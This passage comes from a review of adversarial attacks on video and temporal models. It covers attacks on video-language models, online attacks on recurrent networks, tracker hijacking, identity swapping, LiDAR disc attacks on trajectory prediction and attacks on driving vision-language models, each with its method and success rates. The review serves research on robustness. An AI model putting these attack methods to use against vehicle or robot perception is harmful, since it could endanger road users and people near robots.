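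On driving videos, the patch increased the average length of LLaVA-NeXT-Video's answers from 28 tokens (pieces of words) to 334, and the response time from 1.1 to 9.4 seconds. Two attacks designed for still images produced only 31 and 32.5 tokens, about the same as random noise. Tang, Dai and colleagues see dilution as one reason why image attacks fail on video, but they applied those attacks across the sampled frames in this test, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when only one frame changes. Unlike pooling, attention can also give an unusual frame most of the weight, so dilution has to be measured for each model.

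It would help settle this to alter one, two, four or eight of the frames that a video-language model reads, keeping the budget fixed, and record how often its answer changes. None of these three papers on video-language models reports such an experiment. Without it, the sampling calculation gives the chance that an altered frame reaches the model but not the chance that it changes the answer.

### Query limits and hidden scores

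A service can make query attacks harder by limiting the number of queries or by hiding its scores. Even the more efficient attacks need hundreds or thousands of queries per clip. At ten queries a second, the two-agent attack on C3D would take just under five minutes to make its 2,829 queries, and the heuristic method would take about 22 minutes to make its 12,940. Large video-language models respond more slowly, and Tang, Xiao and colleagues estimate that one query-based attack on such a model may take several hours. A service could also flag an account that submits thousands of nearly identical clips.

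Hiding the scores affects some methods more than others. The attacks that estimate gradients from noise need the probability of the label, because noise that weak rarely changes the label. The agents in the two-agent method learn from falling confidence, and without scores they would get no useful signal until the label flipped. The heuristic method uses the probability to rank frames, but the function g depends only on where the label changes, so an attacker who sees only labels could still run the main search on a less well-chosen set of frames.

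Transfer attacks avoid the obstacles of hidden scores and query limits, and they combine well with query-based attacks. An attacker can prepare a perturbation on a surrogate and then improve it with a small number of queries, as Yan and colleagues do on a modest scale. These obstacles therefore make an attack harder but don't rule it out, particularly when the victim uses a public encoder.

For a vehicle, when the attacker makes the queries may matter more than how many they make. Someone who buys the same model of car could perhaps remove its computer and query it for weeks, with no service provider to limit the queries. But the query attacks in this section compute a perturbation for one recorded clip, and the camera will never record exactly the same frames again. Running the search during the drive is also unrealistic, because a 16-frame clip at 30 frames a second lasts about half a second,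 and completing even 852 queries in that time would require about 1,600 model runs a second.

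## Experiments on live streams, where the future is unseen

An attacker who edits a live stream can change only the current frame and cannot see later ones. If the model has memory, the change also affects how it processes those later frames, so the attacker must choose a perturbation without seeing much of the input that will determine how well it works.

### The current term and the future term

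Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022), in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, set out this problem for recurrent networks that give an output at every frame, such as a steering angle. The attacker chooses a target output for each frame. Let ℓᵢ be a loss that shrinks as the output at frame i gets closer to its target, and let hᵢ be the hidden state when frame i arrives. At frame t, the attacker looks for the perturbation δₜ, no larger than ε, that solves

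minimize ℓₜ(xₜ + δₜ, hₜ) + Σ ℓᵢ(xᵢ + δᵢ, hᵢ), with the sum over i = t + 1, …, T.

The attacker can compute the first term, which concerns the current output. The sum concerns future outputs, which depend on δₜ through the hidden states but also on frames the attacker has not seen.

The five-frame model used earlier to compare frame positions shows why the future term matters. Its state follows hₜ = 0.8 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ and stays at 1.0 on the clean input, and the attacker can change each input by up to 0.6. Suppose the model outputs the sign of its state at every frame, and the attacker wants the output to stay positive through frame 3 and turn negative at frame 4. An attacker who considers only the current output has no reason to lower the state at frame 3, and the largest allowed change at frame 4 then lowers it only to 0.4, which is still positive. An attacker who looks one frame ahead lowers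 the state to 0.4 at frame 3, which keeps the output positive, and then to −0.08 at frame 4. The attacker doesn't need an accurate forecast, because this plan works for any clean fourth input below 0.28.

Joe and colleagues compared four attacks that handle the future term differently:

- The greedy attack ignores it.
- The clairvoyant attack uses the true future frames. Nobody could run it on a real stream, but it gives a ceiling for the others.
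- The predictive attack uses a second network to forecast the next K frames. It optimizes perturbations for the current frame and the forecast frames together, applies only the one for the current frame, and starts again when the next frame arrives.
- The random-future attack, which they call the IID attack, replaces the forecast with frames drawn at random from data collected earlier.

All four may change every frame by up to ε, so the experiments test what an attacker loses by not seeing the future. They don't show how well an attack works when it can change only a few frames.

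### What forecasting adds

The six datasets include camera images, accelerometer readings and hospital records:

| Dataset | Input at each step | Steps | Task | Performance before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One column of a digit image | 28 | Tell 3 from 8 | 96% accuracy |
| FashionMNIST | One column of a clothing image | 28 | Choose among 10 classes | 71% accuracy |
| Mortality | 76 values from a medical record | 48 | Predict a patient's death | 0.86 (area under the ROC curve) |
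| User | Acceleration along three axes | 50 | Identify which of 22 people is walking | 61% accuracy |
| Udacity | Camera image of 64 by 64 pixels | 20 | Predict the steering angle | 0.05 mean squared error |
| Energy | Weather sensor readings | 50 | Predict a building's electricity use | 0.01 mean squared error |

The attacker's targets changed during each sequence, so the attack had to move the output from one label or value to another. On the classification tasks, Joe and colleagues measured the share of steps at which the model gave the target label. At the largest budget shown for each dataset, the predictive attack averaged 98% of the clairvoyant attack's score and 138% of the greedy attack's. An attack using random futures reached 93% of the predictive attack's performance.

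If the clairvoyant attack counts as 100, these averages put the greedy attack at about 71, random futures at 91 and the predictive attack at 98. The random-future attack thus achieves roughly three-quarters of the predictive attack's gain over the greedy attack without any information about what the next frames will show. Knowing how the victim updates its hidden state evidently helps the attacker more than knowing what will happen next, since it lets the random-future attack choose a change that will carry over into later outputs whatever the input turns out to be.

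This holds more for some tasks than for others. In another test, Joe and colleagues made the forecasts less accurate by replacing 40% of each predicted value with random noise. The first four rows of the table give the share of steps with the target label. The last row gives the squared distance from the target steering angle, so lower is better for the attacker.

| Dataset | ε (inputs scaled 0 to 1) | Predictive attack | With spoiled forecasts | Greedy attack |
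|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.08 | 66% | 64% | 56% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.30 | 76% | 74% | 63% |
| Mortality | 0.15 | 85% | 80% | 52% |
| User | 0.30 | 34% | 25% | 28% |
| Udacity | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

On the accelerometer data, the attack did worse with a bad forecast than with none, although the paper reports that the predictive attack still beats the greedy one under noise. On the steering video, looking ahead brought the output only about 15% closer to the target than the greedy attack did. The 98% figure measures matching labels, so it does not cover steering. The evidence that lookahead matters for driving is therefore weaker than the headline result suggests.

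A longer lookahead helped the attack only as long as the forecasts stayed accurate. Beyond that point, the attack was based on predicted frames that didn't match the real ones, and its performance fell.

The same framework allows goals that make sense only on a stream. One version keeps the outputs correct until a chosen moment and causes errors afterwards. Another maximizes the gap between the largest and average errors, on the reasoning that a sudden swing of the steering wheel leaves less time to react than a gradual drift. At ε = 0.08, this second version roughly doubled the gap in the steering test. But the steering video was a recording, so a wrong angle had no effect on the images that followed. In a moving car, every error would change the view, and the forecasting network would have to predict those changes too.

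All these attacks use the victim's weights. When the attacker had only a model of the same design with different weights, attack performance on the classification tasks fell to an average of 63% of the white-box level. On the steering video, with ε = 0.06, the squared distance from the target rose from 0.30 to 0.47, which is worse for the attacker than the white-box greedy attack with a smaller budget.

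### Keeping up with the camera

Forecasting and repeated gradient steps made the predictive attack too slow to run live on the steering video. It needed 0.25 seconds per frame to get within 90% of its best performance, but a new frame arrived about every 0.03 seconds, so the camera would have delivered seven or eight more frames before a perturbation was ready. The experiment in effect paused the stream while the attack ran. Joe and colleagues expect that dedicated hardware or a smaller forecasting network could make the attack fast enough, which is plausible for images of 64 by 64 pixels but harder for the larger models and images of a modern vehicle. Speed is not a problem for slower streams such as the mortality data, where the attack took 0.03 seconds per step and the steps were an hour apart.

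An attacker could keep up with the stream by running about eight computers in rotation or by altering only every eighth frame. In either case, the perturbation would have to work on a frame that had not arrived when the computation began. The second option would be a practical reason to use selected-frame attacks on live streams, but the attack would weaken in the frames between, and these results do not show by how much.

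Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, had already built such a delay into their formulation. Their perturbation at time t may depend only on input up to time t − d − 1, where d is the delay. They also described the attacker's dilemma, which is that as the sequence proceeds, the attacker sees more of the input but has less of it left to alter.

Gong and colleagues do the slow computation in advance. They attacked a network that recognizes ten spoken commands in one-second recordings by adding five 0.01-second bursts of noise, which leaves 95% of the recording unaltered. A slow search, the "expert", first found good moments for the bursts in thousands of complete recordings. They then trained a recurrent network to predict those moments from the sound heard so far. During the attack, this network updates its prediction every 0.01 seconds, and the attacker plays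 a burst as soon as the predicted moment arrives.

At the loudest setting, the network's bursts changed the recognized command in up to 43.5% of recordings, compared with 90.5% for the expert, which had the whole recording. The timing errors suggest that the unseen future explains only part of this difference. The bursts missed the expert's chosen moments by 0.114 seconds on average, and the network's predictions were still off by 0.109 seconds after it had processed the complete recording, so most of the timing error came from imperfect imitation. The expert's search was partly random, which made it harder to imitate. The test mixed the noise into the recording digitally, without the distortion that a loudspeaker and a room would add.

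Joe and colleagues reimplemented this method and compared it with their own on four datasets, aiming to make only the last output wrong. The learned attack achieved 24% to 94% of the clairvoyant attack's performance, and the predictive attack achieved 88% to 100%. But the learned attack is more realistic when frames arrive quickly, because each update needs only one pass through a trained network.

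### Perturbations computed in advance

An attacker can avoid online computation by preparing one universal perturbation in advance and adding it to the stream as it arrives. Li, Neupane and colleagues (2019) chose this approach in *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* because optimizing a perturbation for each frame would take too long.

Li and colleagues attacked C3D, which reads 16 frames at a time, with full knowledge of the model. Their attacker wants the system to miss one action, such as an elderly person's fall, but still recognize everything else. Since the attacker doesn't know when the action will happen, the perturbation has to be present in every frame. An ordinary universal perturbation would expose the attack, because it left only 45% of clips of other actions correctly classified. They therefore trained a network to produce a perturbation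 that makes the model misclassify the target action but not the others, and 88% of the other clips were still classified correctly.

The attacker also doesn't know where each 16-frame window begins. When the perturbation was aligned with the window, it made C3D miss 84.5% of clips of a person applying lipstick. Averaged over all 16 possible alignments, the rate fell to 68.3%. To correct for this, Li and colleagues shifted the perturbation cyclically during training, moving frames from the end to the beginning, and required every shifted version to work. This raised the average to 84%. On a set of hand gestures, the same change raised the rate for "sliding hand right" from 52% to 85%. Hwang and colleagues later dealt with unknown alignment by altering only four frames in 32, but they had to change each one more.

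A single image added to every frame worked just as well on the lipstick clips, with a rate of 87.6%. It did less well on "shaking hand", a gesture with no close counterpart in the dataset, reaching 70.9% against 79.0% for a perturbation that varied over time. The model also classified only 55% of the other gestures correctly when the fixed image was added. A fixed pattern thus seems sufficient when the model recognizes actions mainly by appearance, but less reliable when it has to recognize movement.

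A steering model that reads one frame at a time is much easier to attack online, because it has no hidden state for the attacker to prepare. In *Adversarial Driving*, Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021) tested such a model, based on a design by the chipmaker Nvidia, in a driving simulator. The model turns each front-camera image into a steering value, with −1 for left and 1 for right. To steer the car right, the attacker needs only one sign-gradient step per frame to raise this value. The attack processed 20 to 30 frames a second on a laptop processor and 600 to 700 on a graphics card, so it could keep up with the camera.

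Wu and colleagues also computed a universal perturbation from driving records that can be applied without access to the live image or its gradient. The table shows how far each method moved the steering value on average.

| ε | Random noise | Universal perturbation | New perturbation for each frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.037 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.111 | 0.478 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.129 | 0.733 |
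| 4 | 0.015 | 0.113 | 1.490 |
| 8 | 0.028 | 0.128 | 2.447 |

At ε = 1, the universal perturbation had just under a quarter of the effect of one computed for each frame, and raising ε barely strengthened it. Wu and colleagues explain that a stronger fixed pattern pushes the steering further right on some images but further left on others. The per-frame attack drove the car off the road within seconds, while the universal perturbation mainly made sharp bends hard to take. Unlike the recorded steering video, the simulator responds to the steering, so these results include the effect of one error on the next image. But both attacks altered every frame, and the model had no memory, so the experiments could not test how an altered frame affects the treatment of later clean ones.

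### Choosing when to act

The weak universal perturbation was most dangerous at sharp bends, which suggests that an attacker could save effort by waiting for them. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) developed a rule for choosing when to attack. They tested it on reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, playing five Atari video games.

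At each step t, the agent's network assigns a probability π to every available action a. The attacker computes

c(sₜ) = maxₐ π(sₜ, a) − minₐ π(sₜ, a),

where sₜ is what the agent observes, and attacks only if c is at least some threshold β. In the table-tennis game Pong, c is small while the ball is far away, because moving up or down makes little difference, and large when the ball is about to reach the paddle. The attacker then perturbs the observation so that the agent picks the action it had rated lowest. The rule uses only the current observation, so it works without knowing the future.

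On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking every step, so a well-timed attack can need far fewer perturbations when mistakes matter only at certain moments. The number of camera frames the attacker would have to alter is less clear. The agents received the last four images at each step, and if the perturbation covered all four, it changed three images that had already passed. A live attacker could alter only the newest image, which would then stay in the input for four steps. The timing rule also needs a probability for each action. A model that outputs a single steering angle doesn't provide these probabilities, so the attacker would need another way to identify critical moments.

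Lin and colleagues also tried to lead the agent to a chosen state, using a network that forecasts the game's next images for any sequence of actions. The attacker plans a route to that state, perturbs the current observation so that the agent takes the first action, then plans again. The attack succeeded within 40 steps more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It worked less well in the two with many randomly moving enemies, where the forecasts were less accurate. Traffic is more like those two games, so forecasting could matter more for guiding a vehicle to a particular place than it did for changing the outputs on a recorded video.

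A fixed threshold doesn't control how many attacks the attacker makes. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) instead fixes the number at k and treats the choice of which inputs to attack as a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one by one and must accept or reject each on the spot. The attacker scores each input by how easy it is estimated to be to attack. During the first part of the stream, it only records the k highest scores. After that, it attacks any new input that scores at least as high as the lowest score on the list, updates the list, and stops after k attacks.

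Mladenovic and colleagues tested this on streams of still images, using a substitute model to compute both the scores and the perturbations. With ten attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a one-step gradient attack fooled the victim model 60.7% of the time on randomly chosen images and 82.9% on images chosen by the algorithm. Choosing with full hindsight gave 86.6%, so the algorithm achieved most of the improvement over random choice that hindsight did.

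Their motivating example is an attacker between a car's sensors and its controller, but the mathematical guarantee assumes that inputs arrive in random order, which video frames do not. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the easiest ones to attack come in runs, and a whole run may pass while the attacker is still only watching. The score also treats each image separately, whereas in a temporal model the effect of altering one frame depends on which others the attacker alters.

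### Robot policies

Recent experiments apply these ideas to robots, including ones controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) let the attacker see only the first K frames of a task. The attacker uses these frames to compute one patch, which stays in view for the rest of the task. The patch is optimized to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path. Computing it requires access to the model's internals, such as its attention weights.

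The table shows the share of simulated tasks that OpenVLA, an openly available model, failed under attack. The tasks come from four groups in LIBERO, a robotics benchmark.

| Frames seen | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.4% | 83.2% | 47.0% | 71.0% |
| 20 | 70.4% | 86.4% | 60.2% | 73.8% |
| 30 | 73.8% | 90.7% | 72.8% | 86.6% |
| 40 | 72.4% | 89.7% | 71.7% | 89.1% |

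Tasks could last up to 220 steps in the spatial group and 520 in the long one, so 30 frames is a small part of most of them. Seeing ten more frames hardly helped the attacker. The early frames seem to contain most of what the attacker needs, probably because the scene and the instruction stay the same. A car's surroundings change much faster, so a patch based on one second of driving might not stay effective as long. The test also puts the patch in place at frame K + 1, which leaves no time for the 50 optimization steps or for placing the patch in the scene.

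Computation time remains a problem for attacks that change each image separately. *ADVLA*, the method in *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), takes about 0.36 seconds per image with ε = 4/255 (six iterations of about 0.06 seconds each). This might be fast enough for a slow robot arm, but a camera recording 30 frames a second would capture nearly 11 frames in that time. "Sparse" in the title refers to altering small regions of an image, not to leaving some frames unaltered.

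Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, varied how many frames the attacker alters. They attacked two robot policies, ACT and Baku, and counted an attack as successful only if it caused a safety violation, based on an international standard for robots that work near people. Making a robot stop or abandon its task was not enough. Because it is often unclear what a single frame should contribute to an accident many steps later, they trained a separate model to turn the attacker's long-term goal into a target for each frame.

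The attack succeeded in 52% of cases when the violation was bringing a dangerous tool too close to a person, 67% when it was moving too fast, and 50% when it was a forbidden collision. Huang and colleagues also tested sparser attacks, which altered frames at fixed intervals or more often early in the movement. Attacking early makes sense for a robot because a small error in the arm's position changes every image that follows, even if the policy has no memory. An altered frame can therefore have a lasting effect through the robot's surroundings as well as its hidden state, but a recorded stream can capture only the effect through the hidden state.

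## Experiments on driving systems that remember earlier frames

Driving software rarely acts on the output from a single frame alone. In a common design, a detector draws a box around each object in every camera image, a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one track per object, and the planner works from the tracks. An error in one frame may therefore never reach the planner, but if it corrupts a track, its effect can last long after that frame.

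### What a tracker does with one bad frame

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes two thresholds that control when a track begins and ends. The hit count H is the number of frames in which the detector must find a new object before the tracker creates a track for it. The reserved age R is the number of frames for which the tracker keeps a track that no longer matches any box. The recommended values for a 30-frame-per-second camera are H = 6 and R = 60, so a false box that appears in only one frame never becomes a track, and a car that the detector misses in one frame keeps its track.

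While a car is missing, the tracker has to estimate where it is. It uses a Kalman filter, which stores a position x and a velocity v for each object and alternates between predicting and correcting. For one coordinate, with time measured in frames, a simplified version is

predict: x̂ = x + v

correct: x = x̂ + a(z − x̂), v = v + b(z − x̂),

where z is the position of the detected box, and the gains a and b set how far the filter follows it. A full filter computes the gains from its settings, including the measurement noise covariance, which expresses how noisy the designer expects detections to be. A high value makes the filter rely more on its own prediction. When no box matches, the filter skips the correction and the track continues at its last velocity.

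The tracker matches boxes to tracks by comparing each box with the tracks' predicted positions. It usually measures the overlap by intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

### Sixty frames in a row

To delete a track just by hiding the object, an attacker has to fool the detector in R consecutive frames. If the attack succeeds in each frame with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of fooling all R frames is pᴿ. When R is 60, a success rate of 98% per frame gives a chance of about 30%. A rate of 72%, which Jia and colleagues quote from a road test at 30 km/h, gives a chance of about three in a billion. The attacker needs a rate of 98.9% per frame for an even chance of fooling all 60 frames, and 99.9% for a 95% chance.

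Independence is a doubtful assumption, because a patch usually fails when the angle or the light is wrong, and neither changes much in the thirtieth of a second between frames. Failures should therefore cluster, which makes long unbroken runs of success more likely for the same average success rate. In the extreme case, a patch that either works for a whole drive-past or fails for all of it would delete the track in 98% of drive-pasts. The 30% figure also covers only one particular block of 60 frames. If the patch stays in view for 120 frames, the chance of at least one unbroken run of 60 is about 65%, even if frames are independent.

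The value of R affects the result even more. Jia and colleagues note that deployed systems usually have smaller thresholds than recommended, and they also tested R = 5 and H = 2. With R = 5, an attack with a 98% success rate per frame has a 90% chance of deleting the track, and one with a 72% success rate has a 19% chance.

### Giving a track a false velocity

Tracker hijacking, the attack that Jia and colleagues devised, keeps the track alive and steers it away from the object, so it doesn't need to succeed in many consecutive frames. In the first altered frame, the attacker suppresses the true box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The attacker makes the shift as large as possible, so that the filter infers a high velocity, but small enough for the tracker to match the false box to the existing track. In any further altered frames, the attacker only has to hide the true box.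 The attacker changes only pixels in a patch on the back of the target car and needs the detector's gradients and a copy of the tracker.

Suppose a parked car has a box 60 pixels wide, the gains are a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and the tracker accepts a match when the overlap is at least 0.3. A false box 20 pixels to the side overlaps the prediction by 0.5, so the tracker accepts it. The filter moves the track by 12 pixels and gives it a velocity of 8 pixels per frame. The table shows what happens when the true box returns.

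| Altered frames | Distance between track and car in the next clean frame | Overlap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 pixels | 0.50 | The track returns to the car |
| 2 | 28 pixels | 0.36 | The track returns to the car |
| 3 | 36 pixels | 0.25 | The track moves on without the car |

After one altered frame, the next clean detection brings the velocity back to zero. After three altered frames, clean detections cannot correct the track because the tracker no longer matches the car to it. The track is 492 pixels away from the car after 60 frames without a match.

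With the recommended settings, a false track can last two seconds. The tracker also has no track for the real car until the detector has found it in six frames. This takes 0.2 seconds, in which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres. Jia and colleagues warn that a parked car may seem to pull out, causing an emergency stop, or that a car ahead may seem to move aside, so that the vehicle behind runs into it. The experiment included no planner and no moving vehicle, so it did not test whether either outcome would occur.

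Jia and colleagues drew 100 clips at random from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of dashboard-camera recordings, and then picked 20 by hand, ten for each scenario. They counted an attack as successful if the tracker could no longer match the real car to any existing track once the attack had stopped. This took two to three altered frames on average, and attacks on three consecutive frames succeeded nearly 100% of the time. An attack that only hid the car succeeded at most 25% of the time when it lasted for fewer than R frames. Those successes occurred when the victim vehicle turned while the other car was hidden, which left the old track in the wrong place.

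The near-100% rate is for 20 clips chosen because they suited the attack, so it is weak evidence of how often an attacker would find such an opportunity in traffic. It also applies only if the attacker fools the detector in all three frames. At a 72% success rate per frame, the chance of that is 37% if the frames are independent. The parked cars were easier targets than the moving ones because they already appeared to move backwards relative to the victim, which made the false velocity differ more from the true one.

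Tracker settings affect one-frame attacks in particular, which succeeded in 50% of cases when the measurement noise covariance was 0.1 and in 30% when it was 0.01. This is surprising, because a filter with the lower value follows detections more closely and should pick up more of the false velocity. Hijacking took two to three frames on average whatever the values of R and H, but these values determine how long the damage lasts. With R = 5 and H = 2, the false track would disappear after a sixth of a second, and the real car would be missing for only two frames. A long reserved age protects against hidden objects but also makes a hijacked track last longer.

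### Flooding the tracker and swapping identities

A detection attack that alters every frame can still overwhelm a tracker. *Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) perturbed 300 consecutive frames on each of seven maps in the driving simulator CARLA, causing the detector YOLOv3 to produce large numbers of false boxes. Four trackers' scores on HOTA, which combines how well a tracker finds objects with how consistently it identifies them, fell from 53–56 to 15–17 out of 100. In the worst case, there were almost nine errors for every real object.

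This attack takes one gradient step per frame and carries the perturbation over to the next. In the first frames, it produced few false boxes and left the trackers largely unaffected, which fits Jia and colleagues' view that brief detection errors do little harm. The scores may overstate the danger to a car. When Wu and colleagues used one universal perturbation instead, YOLOv3 labelled most of the false objects as birds, which a driving system that tracks mainly vehicles would often discard.

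An attacker can also corrupt tracks in a crowd by altering only a few frames. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes TraSw, an attack that makes the tracker swap two people's identities when they overlap in the image. The perturbation moves the centre of each person's box towards the other person's track. Against trackers that also compare appearance, it makes each person's features resemble those stored for the other. After the swap, clean detections of the wrong person keep each track alive, so the swap can last until the end of the video, whereas a hijacked track normally expires after R frames.

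Lin and colleagues tested two trackers on three sets of pedestrian videos and let each attack alter up to 20 frames. The table gives success rates for their attack, for tracker hijacking and for hiding the person from the detector. The last column gives the average number of frames that successful swaps needed.

| Tracker | Videos | Hiding the person | Tracker hijacking | Swapping identities | Frames per swap |
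|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairMOT | 2DMOT15 | 92.8% | 92.9% | 93.3% | 4.3 |
| FairMOT | MOT17 | 82.8% | 79.2% | 91.0% | 4.7 |
| FairMOT | MOT20 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 96.5% | 3.9 |
| ByteTrack | 2DMOT15 | 85.1% | 81.9% | 89.9% | 4.1 |
| ByteTrack | MOT17 | 70.4% | 67.5% | 91.1% | 4.2 |
| ByteTrack | MOT20 | 61.9% | 58.7% | 94.8% | 3.5 |

Swapping worked best in every case, and its advantage was largest on MOT20, which has the most crowded videos. Altering one frame was rarely enough, though. On FairMOT, the success rate was 14% to 19% with one altered frame and 63% to 75% with up to five.

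Hiding the person worked about as well as tracker hijacking, which is hard to reconcile with the driving clips, where the success rates were 25% and nearly 100%. These trackers keep lost tracks for about 30 frames, so 20 altered frames should not have been enough to delete one. Hiding probably worked because all the attacks started when the target overlapped with someone else, so a track that lost its person could match another person nearby. The need to fool the detector for many consecutive frames therefore applies mainly to isolated objects, such as a single car ahead on a clear road.

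In most of the videos, about 80% of the people met the overlap condition. Vehicles overlap less often, and Lin and colleagues did not test them. A swap may also matter less to a planner, because both people still have tracks in roughly the right places. It would do more harm if the two were moving in different directions and the planner relied on their past movements.

### Trackers with learned memory

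Some newer trackers store a learned feature vector for each object, called a track query, instead of using a Kalman filter. They update the query at every frame, much as a recurrent network updates its hidden state. Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out of Sight, Out of Track* that this memory smooths over isolated errors but can pass a corrupted state on to later frames.

Two attacks target trackers that remember earlier frames. One fills the tracker's limited number of queries with false objects that look like continuations of real tracks. The other attacks the memory directly, by making each object's current vector as different as possible from its previous one and shrinking it towards zero. In one clip, only frame 10 was altered, but the tracker MeMOTR then lost every pedestrian and did not start tracking again until frame 25, although all the later frames were clean.

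That clip clearly shows perturbation propagation, in which an altered frame affects how the model treats later, unaltered frames, but it is only one example. The average results show it less clearly. On MOT20, the memory attack reduced MeMOTR's HOTA score from 69.6 to 37.7. A 15-frame gap could hardly lower the score that much over a whole sequence, so the averages probably reflect repeated attacks. Computing each perturbation took about three seconds, far too long for a live stream.

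Older attacks had mixed success on these trackers. Tracker hijacking lowered MOTRv2's score on MOT20 only from 59.6 to 58.3, presumably because MOTRv2 has no hand-built motion filter to exploit. A simple attack that floods the detector with false boxes lowered the score to 29.3, slightly further than the new query-flooding attack, which lowered it to 29.6. MeMOTR, which has a long-term memory, still scored 62.5 under the same false-box attack. The memory attack, by contrast, did more damage to MeMOTR than any other attack tested, but left MOTRv2 at 56.7, close to its score without an attack.

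### Making a parked car seem to pull out

After tracking, many driving systems predict where each object will go next. A predictor usually uses several past positions, so a single false position is mixed with correct ones. Yi Yu, Weizhen Han and colleagues tried to overcome this with the OMP-Attack, which they presented in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* at CVPR 2025.

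In their scenario, the attacker places three small cardboard discs near a parked car. The discs add points to the LiDAR sweep and shift the box that the detector draws around the car. The attack works as follows:

1. Take five consecutive frames. Treating each in turn as the latest, compute how the car's position and heading in that frame would have to change for its predicted path to approach the victim's planned path.
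2. Join the five changes into one sequence.
3. Search for disc positions that make the detected box follow that sequence as closely as possible.

An earlier attack targeted only the latest frame. Yu and colleagues compared the two attacks on 50 hand-picked scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of driving recordings with camera and LiDAR data. The predictor read five past steps and forecast six. The table shows the collision rate, the share of scenes in which the two vehicles overlap at some future step. Since the attacker's car is parked, the overlap is presumably with its predicted path rather than a physical collision.

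| Attack | Three steps earlier | Two steps earlier | One step earlier | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 26% | 10% | 24% | 42% |
| Five frames | 38% | 58% | 52% | 64% |

The rates averaged 26% and 53% over the four steps. The five-frame attack was also less sensitive to the victim's position. When the victim was 0.1 metres from the planned spot, the average distance between the two vehicles' paths rose from 7.2 to 10.3 metres under the single-frame attack, but only from 6.4 to 6.7 metres under the five-frame attack. A planner that recalculates at every frame could recover quickly from one false prediction, so sustaining the false predictions matters more here than achieving a higher rate at one moment.

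Part of the gain at the latest step comes from the search method rather than the number of frames. With the older attack's search method, the five-frame attack had a collision rate of 34%, below the single-frame attack's 42%. The new search was also unstable, with collision rates of 50%, 64%, 44% and 68% across its four tested settings. The tests used only 50 scenes, so each scene accounts for two percentage points. When Yu and colleagues reused the disc positions against a different prediction model, the collision rates were 26% for the five-frame attack and 28% for the single-frame attack. The five-frame attack no longer caused more collisions, but it still distorted the predicted path more.

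### Key frames for driving language models

Some driving systems use a vision-language model to answer questions or choose manoeuvres. *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes ADvLM, an attack that uses the model's attention maps to choose key frames. It starts with the first frame, then repeatedly adds the frame whose attention map is least similar to the average map of those already chosen, until it has enough frames. This is meant to cover the different parts of the scene that the model relies on as the car moves.

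The attack computes a perturbation from these frames but adds it to the whole sequence, so its temporal sparsity is zero. It also computes the perturbation over several wordings of the same instruction, because a driver might phrase a request differently.

Only one of the three driving models tested, Dolphins, takes a sequence of frames, up to 16 per question. The attack lowered its score from 42.6 to 33.0 out of 100, compared with 33.6 for an ordinary iterative gradient attack, so choosing key frames and varying the wording added little. In a separate comparison, six key frames worked best, lowering the score to 39.5, the same as in the black-box test. Four frames lowered it only to 42.3 and eight to 41.7, both close to the score without an attack. Using two more or two fewer frames removed most of the effect, which suggests that attention had not picked out the most useful frames. The comparison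 also doesn't show whether randomly chosen frames would have worked as well.

Zhang and colleagues also ran Dolphins on a small autonomous vehicle with the instruction to go straight. The vehicle left its route in seven of ten runs with noise added directly to the model's input, and in none without it. The other two models read one image at a time in these tests, so their results are not evidence about memory. The noise budget was large, at 0.1 on a 0–1 scale, or about 25 out of 255.

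### Whether memory protects a bird's-eye-view detector

Many recent driving models combine their camera images into a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map, a top-down grid of features around the vehicle. Some also keep a BEV memory, reusing the map from earlier frames when they process the current frame. This memory can help or harm a model under attack, depending largely on which frames the attacker can alter.

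Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) compared models with and without information from earlier frames in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*. For BEVDepth and BEVDet, they altered the current frame and left the earlier one clean. For BEVFormer, which updates its memory continuously, they altered every frame. The table gives the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores indicating better detection.

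| Model | Altered frames | Clean score without memory | Clean score with memory | Attacked score without memory | Attacked score with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDepth | Current only | 0.406 | 0.484 | 0.149 | 0.214 |
| BEVDet | Current only | 0.377 | 0.457 | 0.107 | 0.159 |
| BEVFormer-Base | All | 0.413 | 0.518 | 0.159 | 0.145 |
| BEVFormer-Small | All | 0.262 | 0.479 | 0.132 | 0.159 |

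Memory made both BEVFormer models more vulnerable when the attacker altered every frame, measured by the share of the clean score each model kept under attack. BEVFormer-Base kept 28% with memory and 38% without it, while BEVFormer-Small kept 33% and 50%. For BEVDepth and BEVDet, memory raised the share from 37% to 44% and from 28% to 35%. Using shares accounts for the different amounts by which memory improves the BEVFormer models' clean scores. Without that adjustment, memory seems to help only one of the two under a continuous attack. The shares are approximate because Xie and colleagues measured clean scores on the full validation set and attacked scores on a smaller one.

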